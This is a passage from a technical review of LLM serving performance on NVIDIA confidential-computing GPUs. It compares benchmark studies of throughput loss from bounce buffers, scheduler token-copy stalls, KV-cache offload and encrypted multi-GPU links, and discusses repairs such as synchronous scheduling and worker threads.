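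Waiting may have affected Asad and Grunseid's result too. Later in their paper, they attribute a slowdown in another server, SGLang, to blocked token copies and compare vLLM's slowdown to it. If blocked copies caused part of the 2.3 milliseconds in vLLM, launches did not cause all of it.

The two explanations may also apply to different workloads. At 12.25 microseconds per launch, a step would need about 710 launches to account for Yin and Wang's 8.7 milliseconds.

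Researchers could settle the question by adding known amounts of extra work to the same server in both modes. If launches are responsible, 200 extra empty kernels per step should add about 2.5 milliseconds more in confidential mode than in normal mode. If freshly allocated copies are responsible, six more of them per step (about as many as vLLM already makes) should add about 8 milliseconds. If neither has much effect, the delay probably comes from waiting.

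The researchers should time whole steps with an ordinary clock, because Asad and Grunseid found that CUDA's event timer can return negative durations in confidential mode. NVIDIA's release notes for driver 595.91.07 describe a correction, but it makes the program wait for the GPU more often, which could distort the measurement.

### Which bounce buffer the GPU uses

Verma and Drean give Linux's SWIOTLB as an example of the shared memory on the path to the GPU, and they label the buffer with that name in their diagram. Asad and Grunseid traced SWIOTLB in a running guest and saw activity only for the virtual disk and network card, not the GPU. They conclude that NVIDIA's driver manages its own buffers.

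Other evidence supports Asad and Grunseid. Gu and colleagues saw the driver allocate its own shared buffers, and Yang, Sonji and Jog traced a launch that included a direct allocation of shared memory. Verma and Drean did not report a trace, but both 2026 studies used driver version 595.71.05, so their GPUs probably took the same route.

A tester could confirm on any system that the GPU doesn't use SWIOTLB. With the disk and network idle, the tester would copy several gigabytes to the GPU while tracing SWIOTLB activity, then repeat the copy with a much smaller SWIOTLB area. If the GPU doesn't use SWIOTLB, the trace will stay empty and the second copy will be as fast as the first. Enlarging SWIOTLB to speed up the GPU would then waste memory.

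### Direct device assignment

A newer approach, called TEE-IO or trusted I/O, would make these bounce buffers unnecessary. It relies on TDISP, a protocol that lets a confidential VM check a device and then give it access to the VM's private memory. The GPU could read and write that memory directly, while hardware at both ends of the PCIe connection encrypts the traffic. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

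This would remove both the software encryption and the extra copy. Pinned memory should become fast again, and asynchronous copies should no longer block, because the processor would not have to handle the data. Launches should also get faster if the driver no longer has to encrypt commands, but how much faster is hard to predict because their slowness is still unexplained. The VM's own memory encryption and its slower exits to the host would remain.

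The shipping GPU software does not support direct assignment yet. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions* release notes (2025) list single-GPU support for Hopper, the B200 and the RTX Pro 6000 "with a Bounce Buffer". According to Gu and colleagues, the bounce buffer was still the only method for Hopper and Blackwell in driver version 590. In June 2026, Verma and Drean, and Asad and Grunseid, described direct assignment as a future improvement.

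Linux support is arriving in four phases, which Kardashevskiy (2026) lists in a set of patches for AMD processors, *PCI/TSM*:

1. Encrypt the PCIe connection.
2. Lock the device's settings and let the guest accept the device.
3. Give the device secure access to the guest's private memory.
4. Let the guest verify the device through attestation.

KernelNewbies' *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026* (2026) reports that the first phase reached users in February 2026 with Linux 6.19. In that release, trusted firmware or a protected software module coordinates the encryption keys. According to the kernel's merge message for 6.19, this will later allow a confidential VM to request confirmation from the same trusted component that a device can be trusted.

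Kardashevskiy's patches, also from February, cover the second phase for AMD. Intel was further behind. Xu (2026) posted TDX Connect patches in March, but they cover only the encrypted connection, and developers were still discussing them in July in a Linux mailing-list thread on the "tdx_host" device. Only the third phase can eliminate the bounce buffer. The 6.18.5 guest kernel in NVIDIA's Kata stack predates even the first phase.

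No public GPU benchmark appears to use direct assignment, so operators planning a deployment in December 2026 should assume that their GPUs will need bounce buffers.

NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin, may change the path in another way. It entered production in 2026, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. StorageReview reports that the platform's processors connect to the GPUs over NVIDIA's NVLink-C2C at up to 1.8 TB per second, far faster than PCIe. VentureBeat describes every connection in the rack as encrypted. None of these reports gives copy or launch speeds in confidential mode.

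## Serving benchmarks on a single GPU

For a model that stays loaded on one GPU, testers have measured throughput losses from under 1% to about 40%, and a few workloads lose more. The serving software accounts for much of that range, especially how its scheduler handles copying each new token back from the GPU. None of these tests uses Kata, and most compare a confidential VM with a normal one, which leaves out any slowdown from moving from a container to a VM.

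### Tests on Hopper

Later papers often cite an early figure from Phala. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss below 7% for most queries and close to zero for large models. An H100 handling one request at a time generated 132.4 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B in normal mode and 123.3 in confidential mode. With Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter model, the loss was 4.6%.

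The near-zero result deserves less weight. It comes from a 70-billion-parameter Llama compressed to 4 bits per weight, which produced only 2.5 tokens per second on the H100, or one every 400 milliseconds. The GPU can read 40 GB of weights in about 10 milliseconds, so slow software must have been the bottleneck. Confidential mode added 0.6 milliseconds per token to the 8B model and 0.7 to Phi-3. A similar delay would be negligible in a 400-millisecond step but noticeable if the large model ran at a normal speed.

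Chrapek and colleagues found losses of 4.4% to 7.5% on an H100, with the smallest losses for large batches and long prompts. They rented a confidential machine and a normal one from Azure, so a difference between the two physical servers may have affected the result.

Most later tests found larger losses. In *ENCLAVEX*, for example, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) compared confidential and normal VMs on an H200 as a baseline for their own security system.

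| Test | GPU and processor | Model and engine | Load | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 NVL | Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM 0.5.4 | One request at a time | 6.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H200 NVL | Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM 0.5.4 | One request at a time | 8.8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 NVL, AMD EPYC 9V84 | Llama 2 7B, vLLM 0.8.5 | Various batch sizes and prompt lengths | 4.4% to 7.5% |
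| Wang and colleagues | H100, Intel with TDX | Mistral 7B, engine not named | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Intel with TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, engine not named | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | H200, Intel with TDX | Qwen3.6-27B, vLLM 0.22.1 | Many requests at once | 11.2% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 NVL, Intel Xeon 6900 series with TDX | Llama 3.1 8B, TensorRT-LLM 0.17.0 | Batches of 1 to 64 | Probably 26% to 39% |

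The last row needs an explanation because Schambach and colleagues report differences of 35.0% to 62.8% "relative to" the normal VM. If these were losses, the time between tokens should have risen by 54% to 169%, but they measured rises of only 35% to 74%. If they divided by the confidential speed instead, the expected rises are 35% to 63%, much closer to the measurements. The losses would then be about 26% to 39%, with the largest at a batch size of one.

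Even the lower range far exceeds the losses Zhu and colleagues found with a model of the same size. The prompts and answers were only 128 tokens each, and 8-bit weights made each step quick. A fixed delay therefore took up a larger share of the time. The version of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference engine, was also much older than the one Verma and Drean describe as adapted to confidential mode.

### Queues and early saturation on Google Cloud

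Throughput was lower on the confidential server, falling from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second with Mistral (a 15.0% loss) and from 994 to 820 with Qwen (17.5%). Wang and colleagues report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the confidential speed. Their percentages are useful for planning because they show how much more capacity an operator needs to match the normal server's output.

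Time to first token (TTFT) rose by 22% with Mistral, from 280 seconds in normal mode, and by 28% with Qwen, from 395 seconds. Waits that long almost certainly come from queueing. The test sent 10 requests per second to Mistral and 5 to Qwen, while in a second test the normal servers finished at most about 1.5 and 1.0 per second. Requests piled up, and the server took longer to work through them in confidential mode. The rise in TTFT therefore mostly reflects the throughput loss and is a poor guide to waiting times on a server with enough capacity.

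The second test kept a fixed number of requests in progress, starting a new one whenever another finished. With Mistral, throughput levelled off at 80 to 100 simultaneous requests in both modes. With Qwen, the confidential server reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second at 32 simultaneous requests, while the normal server kept improving until it reached 1.01 requests per second at 40.

At 32 requests, the median TTFT with Qwen was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in normal mode. The confidential server was already full, so new requests had to wait, while the normal server still had room. At 40 and 50 requests, when both servers were full, the difference shrank to 9.7%.

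Wang and colleagues did not profile the servers, so it is unclear why the confidential one filled up sooner. It may have had less GPU memory for key-value (KV) caches, which hold intermediate results for each request's text so far. At 16 bits per weight, Qwen3-30B-A3B leaves less than 20 GB of an 80 GB GPU for these caches. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode reserves 700 MB on a B200, and a similar reservation on the H100 could leave room for fewer requests. Comparing the cache size that the server reports at start-up in each mode would test this.

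### Tests on Blackwell

The three Blackwell studies in the table come from companies that sell confidential AI services: Confidential.ai (Asad and Grunseid), Phala (Yin and Wang) and Tinfoil (Verma and Drean). These companies could benefit from reporting a small performance loss, which makes confidential services more attractive, or a large loss on unmodified software, which makes their own tuning look valuable. All three studies used Intel processors with TDX.

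| Test | GPU | Model | Engine | Simultaneous requests | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B | SGLang 0.5.13, unmodified | 16 to 64 | 34.4% to 38.9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Nemotron-3-Super-120B | SGLang 0.5.13, overlap off | 16 to 64 | 1.7% to 2.8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | SGLang, patched | 1 to 32 | Between a 0.2% gain and a 0.6% loss |
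| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | vLLM | Not given | 13.0% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma 4 31B | vLLM | 128 | 14.2% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | vLLM | Not given | 24.6% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | vLLM | Not given | 27.6% |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | Gemma 4 31B, short texts | vLLM 0.22.0 | 8 | 22.0% |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | Gemma 4 31B, long texts | vLLM 0.22.0 | 8 | 11.0% |

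The Yin and Wang results come from single runs, and Verma and Drean generally ran each test once per mode. Asad and Grunseid found that single runs of a later multi-GPU test varied by about 2 percentage points, so a loss below 1% may be indistinguishable from no loss. They also warn that a confidential GPU can stay slow after earlier programs used it. One of their early runs showed a 16% loss on a workload that lost only 2% after a clean reboot.

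The measured loss also depends on the test. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13%, 21% and 26% with the same Qwen3.6-27B model on a B300. They attribute the gap between 13% and 26% mainly to timing, because the 26% covers only the period after the server had warmed up. Their smallest loss, 1.1% with GPT-OSS-120B, comes from a test that sent 1.19 requests per second. Both servers kept up with that load, so the test shows that confidential mode had capacity to spare but doesn't measure how much capacity it lost.

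Of their four models in the table, the two that lost more than 20% are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. Yin and Wang think such models need more small copies between processor and GPU. For the Gemma models, the mixture's shorter time per token could explain the difference by itself. Confidential mode added about 70 microseconds per output token to the ordinary model and 68 to the mixture, which lost a larger share because its tokens took less time without confidential mode. The Qwen models fit the copying explanation better, since confidential mode added 45 microseconds to the ordinary model and 62 to the mixture. These comparisons assume that each pair ran with the same number of requests.

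### How a token copy stalls the scheduler

An inference server's scheduler runs on the CPU. For each decode step, it chooses which requests to run, prepares their inputs and launches the work on the GPU.

Many servers keep the GPU busy by preparing the next step while the GPU computes the current one. Confidential mode removes this overlap because copying the new tokens blocks the scheduler until the GPU has finished.

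Suppose the GPU needs 5 milliseconds per step and the scheduler needs 3. Losing the overlap between them lengthens each step from 5 milliseconds to 8, and throughput falls by 37.5%. If the GPU needs 20 milliseconds instead, losing the overlap lengthens the step to 23, and throughput falls by only 13%. This is one reason small models on fast GPUs can lose so much throughput.

The Qwen3-8B test by Asad and Grunseid closely resembles the first case. With 64 requests, time per output token (TPOT) rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds and GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. The GPU drew less power, 543 watts instead of 687, but it produced far fewer tokens, so each token took about 29% more GPU energy.

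In the Nemotron test, the loss was about 2% compared with a normal server, with overlap off in both modes. SGLang turns overlap off for this model because part of it needs the result of one step before the next can begin.

### Why studies disagree about vLLM and SGLang

In *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs*, Park and Thans (2026) measured offline throughput, where all requests are available from the start, on machines with AMD SEV and Intel TDX. They found overheads of 1% to 13% with vLLM and 3% to 66% with SGLang. Verma and Drean, by contrast, found that vLLM was the slower engine, with time per token rising by about 30% or more, compared with as little as 1% for an engine adapted to confidential mode.

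Differences between engine versions probably explain much of the disagreement. SGLang has long overlapped scheduling with GPU work by default. Zhu and colleagues and Chrapek and colleagues tested vLLM versions from before it added its equivalent, asynchronous scheduling. This may be one reason they measured small losses. By 2026 asynchronous scheduling was vLLM's default. Verma and Drean compared unmodified vLLM with versions of SGLang and TensorRT-LLM that NVIDIA had adapted, and NVIDIA also used a modified SGLang in its B300 benchmark. An engine's name alone is therefore a poor guide to its speed in confidential mode.

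The 66% may also overstate the loss. Park and Thans report an overhead of more than 150% for another workload, but throughput can't fall by more than 100% of its normal level. If they divided the difference in speed by the confidential speed for every workload, the 66% corresponds to a 40% loss of normal throughput, close to the worst result for unmodified SGLang on the B200.

They also found that some compiler settings that speed up SGLang in normal mode slow it down in confidential mode. One of these, max-autotune, tries several versions of a GPU function and keeps the fastest. Asad and Grunseid found that the usual GPU timer is unreliable in confidential mode, so this kind of tuning may choose a slow version.

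### Repair one: synchronous scheduling

The simplest repair is to turn off asynchronous scheduling, which takes one start-up option in vLLM. The scheduler then waits for each step's tokens before it prepares the next step. Yin and Wang tested this on a B300 with Qwen3.6-27B and 128 simultaneous requests:

| Mode and scheduling | Tokens per second | TPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, asynchronous | 4,522 | 23.64 ms |
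| Confidential, asynchronous | 3,550 | 31.10 ms |
| Normal, synchronous | 4,153 | 26.56 ms |
| Confidential, synchronous | 4,104 | 26.92 ms |

With asynchronous scheduling on, confidential mode reduced throughput by 21.5%. Turning asynchronous scheduling off raised the confidential server's throughput by 554 tokens per second, closing 57% of the gap.

The remaining loss of 418 tokens per second has two causes. Synchronous scheduling accounts for 369 tokens per second, and it slows the normal server by the same amount, or 8.2%. The other 49 are the difference between the confidential and normal servers when both use synchronous scheduling, a loss of 1.2%. Yin and Wang therefore conclude that confidential mode hardly slows the server with suitable scheduling. For an operator, however, the relevant loss from switching to the repaired confidential server is 9.2%, because the normal server could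 have kept its faster asynchronous scheduling.

The table also shows that asynchronous scheduling made the normal server 9% faster but the confidential one 13% slower. Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown to the overhead of managing copies that are meant to overlap but run one after another, although they did not trace this inside the driver. On an H200, which is a Hopper GPU, the confidential server gained nothing from asynchronous scheduling but ran at nearly the same speed, with 3,106 tokens per second compared with 3,133 under synchronous scheduling.

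The repair is less effective for the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mixture of experts. Synchronous scheduling raised its confidential throughput from 3,981 to 4,296 tokens per second, reducing the loss from 25% to 19% relative to the normal asynchronous server's 5,282. Yin and Wang estimate the loss due to confidentiality at about 5%, so most of the rest comes from giving up asynchronous scheduling.

### Repair two: a worker thread

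The second repair keeps the overlap by moving the token copy to a separate thread. The copy still blocks, but it blocks only that worker thread, and the scheduler can go on preparing the next step. Yin and Wang needed about 30 lines of code to add this to vLLM. Their tests on newly started VMs gave these results in tokens per second:

| Simultaneous requests | Confidential, asynchronous | Confidential, synchronous | Confidential, worker thread | Normal, asynchronous |
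|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,629 | 3,856 | 3,942 | 4,653 |
| 512 | 5,026 | 5,004 | 5,518 | 6,020 |

At 512 requests, the worker thread cut the throughput loss from 16.5% to 8.3%, recovering 492 of the 994 lost tokens per second, or about half the gap. At 128 requests, it recovered 31% of the gap. According to the paper's abstract, the fix recovers up to 92% of the gap, but that figure is the patched server's throughput as a percentage of normal throughput.

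Synchronous scheduling also helped less here, raising confidential throughput at 128 requests by 6%, compared with 16% in the previous test. Yin and Wang had to return the B300 before they could repeat the worker-thread test. When they added the same repair to vLLM on an H200, it raised confidential throughput by 6% to 7%.

Asad and Grunseid report recovering more of the lost performance with SGLang. Besides using the worker thread, they stopped the server from requesting pinned memory and replaced the unreliable timer. Their headline loss of under 1% is not an after-patch figure for the Qwen3-8B model that lost up to 39%, because it was measured on the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. A more direct comparison is TPOT on a single GPU, which the patches cut from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds. If this was the Qwen3-8B workload, which took 5.48 milliseconds in normal mode, each token still took about 3%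 longer.

They also tried the patched server with ten combinations of prompt and answer length. The median loss was 1.2%. The largest was 6.5%, for prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024.

### Single requests and speculative decoding

A server that handles one request at a time has little GPU work to overlap with a fixed delay. On the H100, Zhu and colleagues measured a 6.8% loss in tokens per second with one request, but only a 3.2% loss in completed requests when the server could batch them freely. But in the unmodified SGLang test, the loss grew from 34% with 16 requests to 39% with 64, perhaps because the scheduler had more to prepare for each step.

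Speculative decoding speeds up single requests in normal mode by using a quick method to guess several tokens ahead, which the main model then checks in one step. Each round requires more communication between processor and GPU, so confidential mode slows speculative decoding more than ordinary decoding. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raised the overhead of confidential mode on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. If these figures refer to time per token, as in most of their decoding tests, the loss in speed rises from about 19% to 41%.

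Turning off speculative decoding could still be a mistake. If speculative decoding doubles a normal server's speed from 100 to 200 tokens per second, a confidential server would reach about 118 with it and 81 without. At these overheads, it is worth keeping if it makes the normal server at least 1.4 times as fast.

One of the largest losses occurred when both conditions were present. Yin and Wang tested GLM-4.7-Flash with speculative decoding on a B300 and found slowdowns of 1.30 to 2.42 times, depending on the number of requests. The slowdown was greatest with a single request, where throughput fell by 59%.

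Online services can also slow down more than offline tests suggest, because slower processing lengthens the queue. Park and Thans found that the overhead in total response time was often twice the overhead in offline throughput. Chunked prefill, which splits long prompts into pieces so that other requests can run between them, increased the overhead further because each piece requires another round of encrypted communication.

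### Restoring a saved cache

When GPU memory runs short, a server can move part of a KV cache to CPU memory and restore it later. Yin and Wang tested this on a B300 with the small model Qwen2.5-3B. Each request reused a long opening text whose cache took up 1.1 GiB. TTFT rose from 405 milliseconds in normal mode to 935 in confidential mode, an increase of 131%. On the slower RTX Pro 6000, the increase was 43%.

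Slower copying explains only a small part of the B300 result. At the speeds measured with one GPU context, moving 1.1 GiB takes about 21 milliseconds in normal mode and 105 in confidential mode. The difference of 84 milliseconds is less than a sixth of the 530 that confidential mode added. Most of the delay probably came from the cache transfers and the scheduler's copies interfering with each other. Switching to synchronous scheduling reduced TTFT to 413 milliseconds, which supports this explanation.

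The server can also move less data. vLLM's default settings saved far more of the cache than the server restored. When Yin and Wang saved only blocks that had appeared at least twice, the amount saved fell from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB. On the RTX Pro 6000, this cut TTFT in confidential mode from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

Discarding the cache and recomputing it is sometimes faster than swapping it in and out. Park and Thans found that in confidential mode, swapping could make total response time 50% longer than recomputing did.

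### Models that do not fit or do not stay

Offloading keeps some of a model's weights in the processor's memory and sends them to the GPU when needed. *PipeLLM* (2024) tested OPT-66B, an older model that needs 132 GB, on an H100 with 80 GB. At least 52 GB of weights did not fit on the GPU, so the server had to send them repeatedly across the slow path. Confidential mode reduced throughput by up to 88.2%. Park and Thans report an overhead of more than 150% for offloading, which is a loss of more than 60% if they divided by the confidential speed.

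PipeLLM predicts which data the GPU will need next and encrypts it while the GPU is still calculating. A larger GPU or a smaller model would avoid the transfers.

Swapping whole models causes a similar loss for a different reason. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* tested an H100 that served three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each but could hold only one at a time. The server batched requests by model and swapped models between batches. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31% to 41%.

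Once a model was on the GPU, it processed requests at the same rate in both modes. The loss came from loading models, since removing one took at most 0.01 seconds. Answers were only 50 tokens long, so the GPU did little computation relative to the time spent on each load. Even in normal mode, it spent less than half its time on inference.

| Time limit per request | Finished in time, normal | Finished in time, confidential |
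|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 70% | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 85% | 70% |
| 80 seconds | Over 90% | Over 90% |

An operator with relaxed deadlines may therefore be able to swap models in confidential mode without missing many of them. The server in this test loaded models with ordinary PyTorch. A loader built for confidential mode, such as Yin and Wang's, could shorten each swap considerably.

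## Serving benchmarks on several GPUs

When a model runs on several GPUs, confidential mode also affects the traffic between them. In published tests, servers with software adapted to confidential mode mostly lost 1% to 7.5% of their throughput, although short answers raised the loss to 14%. A server with unmodified software lost 30% to about 50%.

### How GPUs share a model

A model needs several GPUs when its weights don't fit on one or when one would be too slow. With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer and computes part of every result. Before the model can continue, an operation called an all-reduce must add up these partial results and give every GPU the sum. Verma and Drean explain that this happens after each of the two main parts of a layer, so a model with 60 layers needs about 120 all-reduces per decode step.

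Mixture-of-experts models can use expert parallelism, in which each GPU holds some of the experts whole. Each token's data travels to the GPUs with the experts it needs and back. Servers often combine this with data parallelism, in which each GPU handles the attention layers for its own share of the requests, so those layers need no all-reduce.

If a model represents each token as 4,096 two-byte numbers, an all-reduce for one request carries 8 KB during decode and 8 MB during prefill of a 1,024-token prompt. The time taken by the smaller exchange depends almost entirely on latency, while the time taken by the larger one depends mainly on bandwidth.

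### Encrypted links on Blackwell

The GPUs in an HGX server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast interconnect, through chips called NVSwitches. In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, one confidential VM takes all the GPUs and switches, and the traffic between GPUs stays unencrypted. NVIDIA presents the lack of encryption as a way to improve performance. An answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic, but adds that equipment for reading NVLink signals may be hard to get.

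Blackwell encrypts link traffic with dedicated hardware, which runs at or near the link's full speed according to another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. The encryption also lets several tenants share the switches. Yin and Wang ran two confidential VMs with two GPUs each on one B300 server at the same time, and neither VM could see the other's GPUs. Setting up such a group of GPUs took 10 to 20 seconds, which would add to a VM's start-up time. A tenant still cannot use attestation to check the host software that configures the switches.

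Encryption also prevents the switches from adding numbers for the GPUs. In normal mode, each GPU can send its numbers to the switch once, and the switch adds them and distributes the sum. In confidential mode, the GPUs pass the data among themselves and do the additions. In a ring of eight GPUs, a common arrangement, each GPU sends 1.75 times as much data as it contributes to the sum. The change affects tensor parallelism most, because expert parallelism moves data without adding it up, so it gains little from the switch's arithmetic.

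### Link speed and latency

Asad and Grunseid measured the links between four B200s:

| Test | Normal | Confidential | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes by the GPUs' copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | 11% loss |
| Writes by the GPUs' computing cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | 18% loss |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% loss |
| All-to-all, the pattern in expert parallelism | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% loss |
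| Latency of a short write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The speeds in the first two rows are probably totals over all 12 sender-receiver pairs. For all-reduce and all-to-all, the paper gives a loss of 10%, but the speeds it reports imply losses of 16% and 13%.

Verma and Drean conclude that the GPU's firmware adds a fixed delay to each exchange, and that software can do little about it. In confidential mode, a small exchange took 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell and 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper. Encryption probably doesn't cause the extra latency, since Hopper's links are unencrypted. Large transfers kept 89% of their normal bandwidth on Blackwell and 94% on Hopper.

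A serving result casts doubt on the second part of that conclusion. At 10 microseconds each, 120 all-reduces would add 1.2 milliseconds to every decode step. That increase would have been obvious in Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU test, where a normal server handling one request took about 5.8 milliseconds per token, but the confidential server took 5.7 milliseconds. The link benchmarks may have launched each exchange separately and measured the launch delay, which was about 12 microseconds on one B200. A server that replays its exchanges within a CUDA graph would avoid most of that launch delay.

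### Three serving tests

All three tests used Intel TDX and the same version of NVIDIA's driver.

| | NVIDIA | Asad and Grunseid | Verma and Drean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | HGX B300, number in use not given | Four or eight B200s | Eight B300s |
| Model | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | Kimi K2.6 |
| Engine | SGLang 0.5.12, patched | SGLang, patched | vLLM 0.21.0, unmodified |
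| Split | Not given | Tensor parallelism | Tensor parallelism |
| Simultaneous requests | 4 to 256 | 1 to 128 | 1 to 32 |
| Throughput loss | 1.0% to 7.5% | About 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four; 14% for short answers | 30% to 48% |
| Increase in time per output token | About 1% to 8% | Not given | 49% to 118% |

NVIDIA tested prompts of 1,024 and 8,192 tokens, both with 1,024-token answers. The loss averaged 4.9% for the shorter prompts and 2.8% for the longer ones. NVIDIA's 14 results averaged 96% of normal performance, and only two reached the 98% it advertises. The model must have used at least two GPUs, because its weights take up roughly 400 GB and a B300 has 288 GB of memory.

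Two details could make NVIDIA's figures look better than an operator's results. The baseline ran without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which can speed up exchanges between GPUs. If that option speeds up the normal server but not the confidential one, an operator who already uses it would see a larger loss. NVIDIA also lists TTFT among the metrics it collected but omits it from the results table, although TTFT would show any extra prefill delay most clearly.

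### Why unmodified vLLM lost so much more

The engine probably accounts for most of the gap between Kimi's results and the others. Both SGLang tests used NVIDIA's patches, which move the blocking token copy to a worker thread. The patches also let SGLang run an all-reduce and the calculation after it as one GPU function without the switch's help, instead of falling back to slower separate functions. Verma and Drean also tested Kimi with several engines, and they report that an adapted engine can keep the increase as low as 1% for larger models too.

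Slower launches add to vLLM's disadvantage, because it splits its CUDA graphs and each launch takes even longer with several Blackwell GPUs. Verma and Drean don't break down Kimi's delay, so it is unclear how much comes from launches, token copies or the loss of switch arithmetic. Running the same model in vLLM with only the worker thread added would measure one of these.

The loss also changes differently with load in each benchmark. Kimi's throughput loss shrank from 48% with one request to 30% with 32, as expected from a fixed delay per step. With patched SGLang, MiniMax had no measurable loss at one to eight requests and lost 5.4% at 64 and 128. The patches seem to remove the fixed delay per step, and the remaining loss grows with the load. In NVIDIA's tests with short prompts, the loss also rose at first, from 2.0% at four requests to 7.5% at 128, but fell to 4.6% at 256. NVIDIA doesn't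 explain the drop or say how many times it ran each test.

### How longer answers dilute the cost

Asad and Grunseid varied the answer length while keeping prompts at 1,024 tokens and the load at 32 simultaneous requests. With 256-token answers, the normal server produced 1,701 tokens per second and the confidential one 1,456, or 14.4% fewer. At those speeds, 32 answers took 4.82 seconds in normal mode and 5.63 seconds in confidential mode.

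Doubling the answers to 512 tokens left the difference almost unchanged at 0.80 seconds. With 2,048-token answers, Asad and Grunseid ran five repetitions per mode on two occasions, and the medians differed by 0.95 and 0.73 seconds. The confidential server therefore seems to lose about 0.8 seconds per 32 requests, or 25 milliseconds per request, regardless of the length of the answer. A longer answer spreads this delay over more tokens:

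throughput loss ≈ requests completed per second in confidential mode × 0.025 seconds.

At 256 tokens per answer, the confidential server completed 5.7 requests per second, which gives a loss of 14%. At 2,048 tokens, it completed 1.2 per second, which gives 3%. The same formula also roughly fits their tests with other loads and prompt lengths:

| Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Simultaneous requests | Measured loss | Loss from the formula |
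|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 256 | 32 | 14.4% | 14.2% |
| 1,024 | 512 | 32 | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 32 | 5.2% and 7.0% | 5.8% |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 32 | 2.8% and 3.6% (medians) | 3% |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 1 | 2.4% gain | 0.2% |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 128 | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 32 | 3.9% | 5.7% |
| 32,768 | 2,048 | 16 | 0.4% gain | 1.4% |

The 25 milliseconds come from these same results, so the table shows only that one constant can roughly describe them all. Single runs vary by about 2 percentage points, and all 15 are within 3 points of the formula. The constant would probably differ for another model or server.

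### Whether encrypted prefill traffic causes the delay

Asad and Grunseid attribute the remaining loss mainly to the encrypted all-reduces during prefill. Each request has only one prefill, which explains why the loss is a smaller share of the total time when answers are longer. The GPUs were also busier in confidential mode, which they interpret as time spent encrypting, but a GPU can also count as busy while it waits for data from another GPU.

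Prompt length provides a better test, because a prompt four times as long requires the GPUs to exchange four times as much data during prefill. With 1,024-token answers, 32 requests took 0.7 to 1.0 seconds longer in confidential mode when the prompts had 1,024 tokens, but only 0.5 seconds longer when they had 4,096. Prompts of 32,768 tokens should have slowed down most if the data exchange were the cause, but they showed no loss. A fixed delay for starting each request fits these results better. Launches could cause such a delay. A launch took about 28 microseconds longer in a confidential VM with eight GPUs than on one normal GPU, so 900 extra launches per request would add 25 milliseconds.

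Another of their experiments does support a link with prompt length. It used 256-token answers and 32 simultaneous requests, with overlapping scheduling and part of the CUDA graphs turned off:

| Prompt length | Loss for MiniMax-M2.7, attention split across pairs of GPUs | Loss for Qwen3.5-397B, attention not split |
|---|---|---|
| 4k tokens | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8k tokens | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16k tokens | 11.4% | 2.2% |
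| 32k tokens | 14.5% | 1.9% |

Asad and Grunseid conclude that long prompts favour data and expert parallelism over tensor parallelism, because unsplit attention layers need no all-reduce. The two columns differ in model and number of GPUs (four for MiniMax and eight for Qwen) as well as in type of parallelism, although they say only the parallelism differs. Running one model both ways on the same GPUs would be a fairer test.

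The settings also matter. With 32k prompts, MiniMax took about 96 milliseconds longer per request in this experiment. The same delay would have reduced throughput by about 5% in the earlier 32k test, but that test used the recommended settings and showed no loss. Overlap scheduling and CUDA graphs don't change how much data the GPUs exchange, so encrypted traffic probably isn't the whole explanation.

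### Using fewer GPUs per copy of the model

Both studies that compared a four-way split with an eight-way split found a smaller loss with four GPUs. For MiniMax, Asad and Grunseid measured 1.5% instead of about 3%. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs, but Verma and Drean found a much larger one with Kimi on unmodified vLLM:

| Simultaneous requests | Throughput loss, four GPUs | Throughput loss, eight GPUs |
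|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

(Their other table for Kimi on eight GPUs implies a 48% loss with one request, not 54%. They don't explain the difference.)

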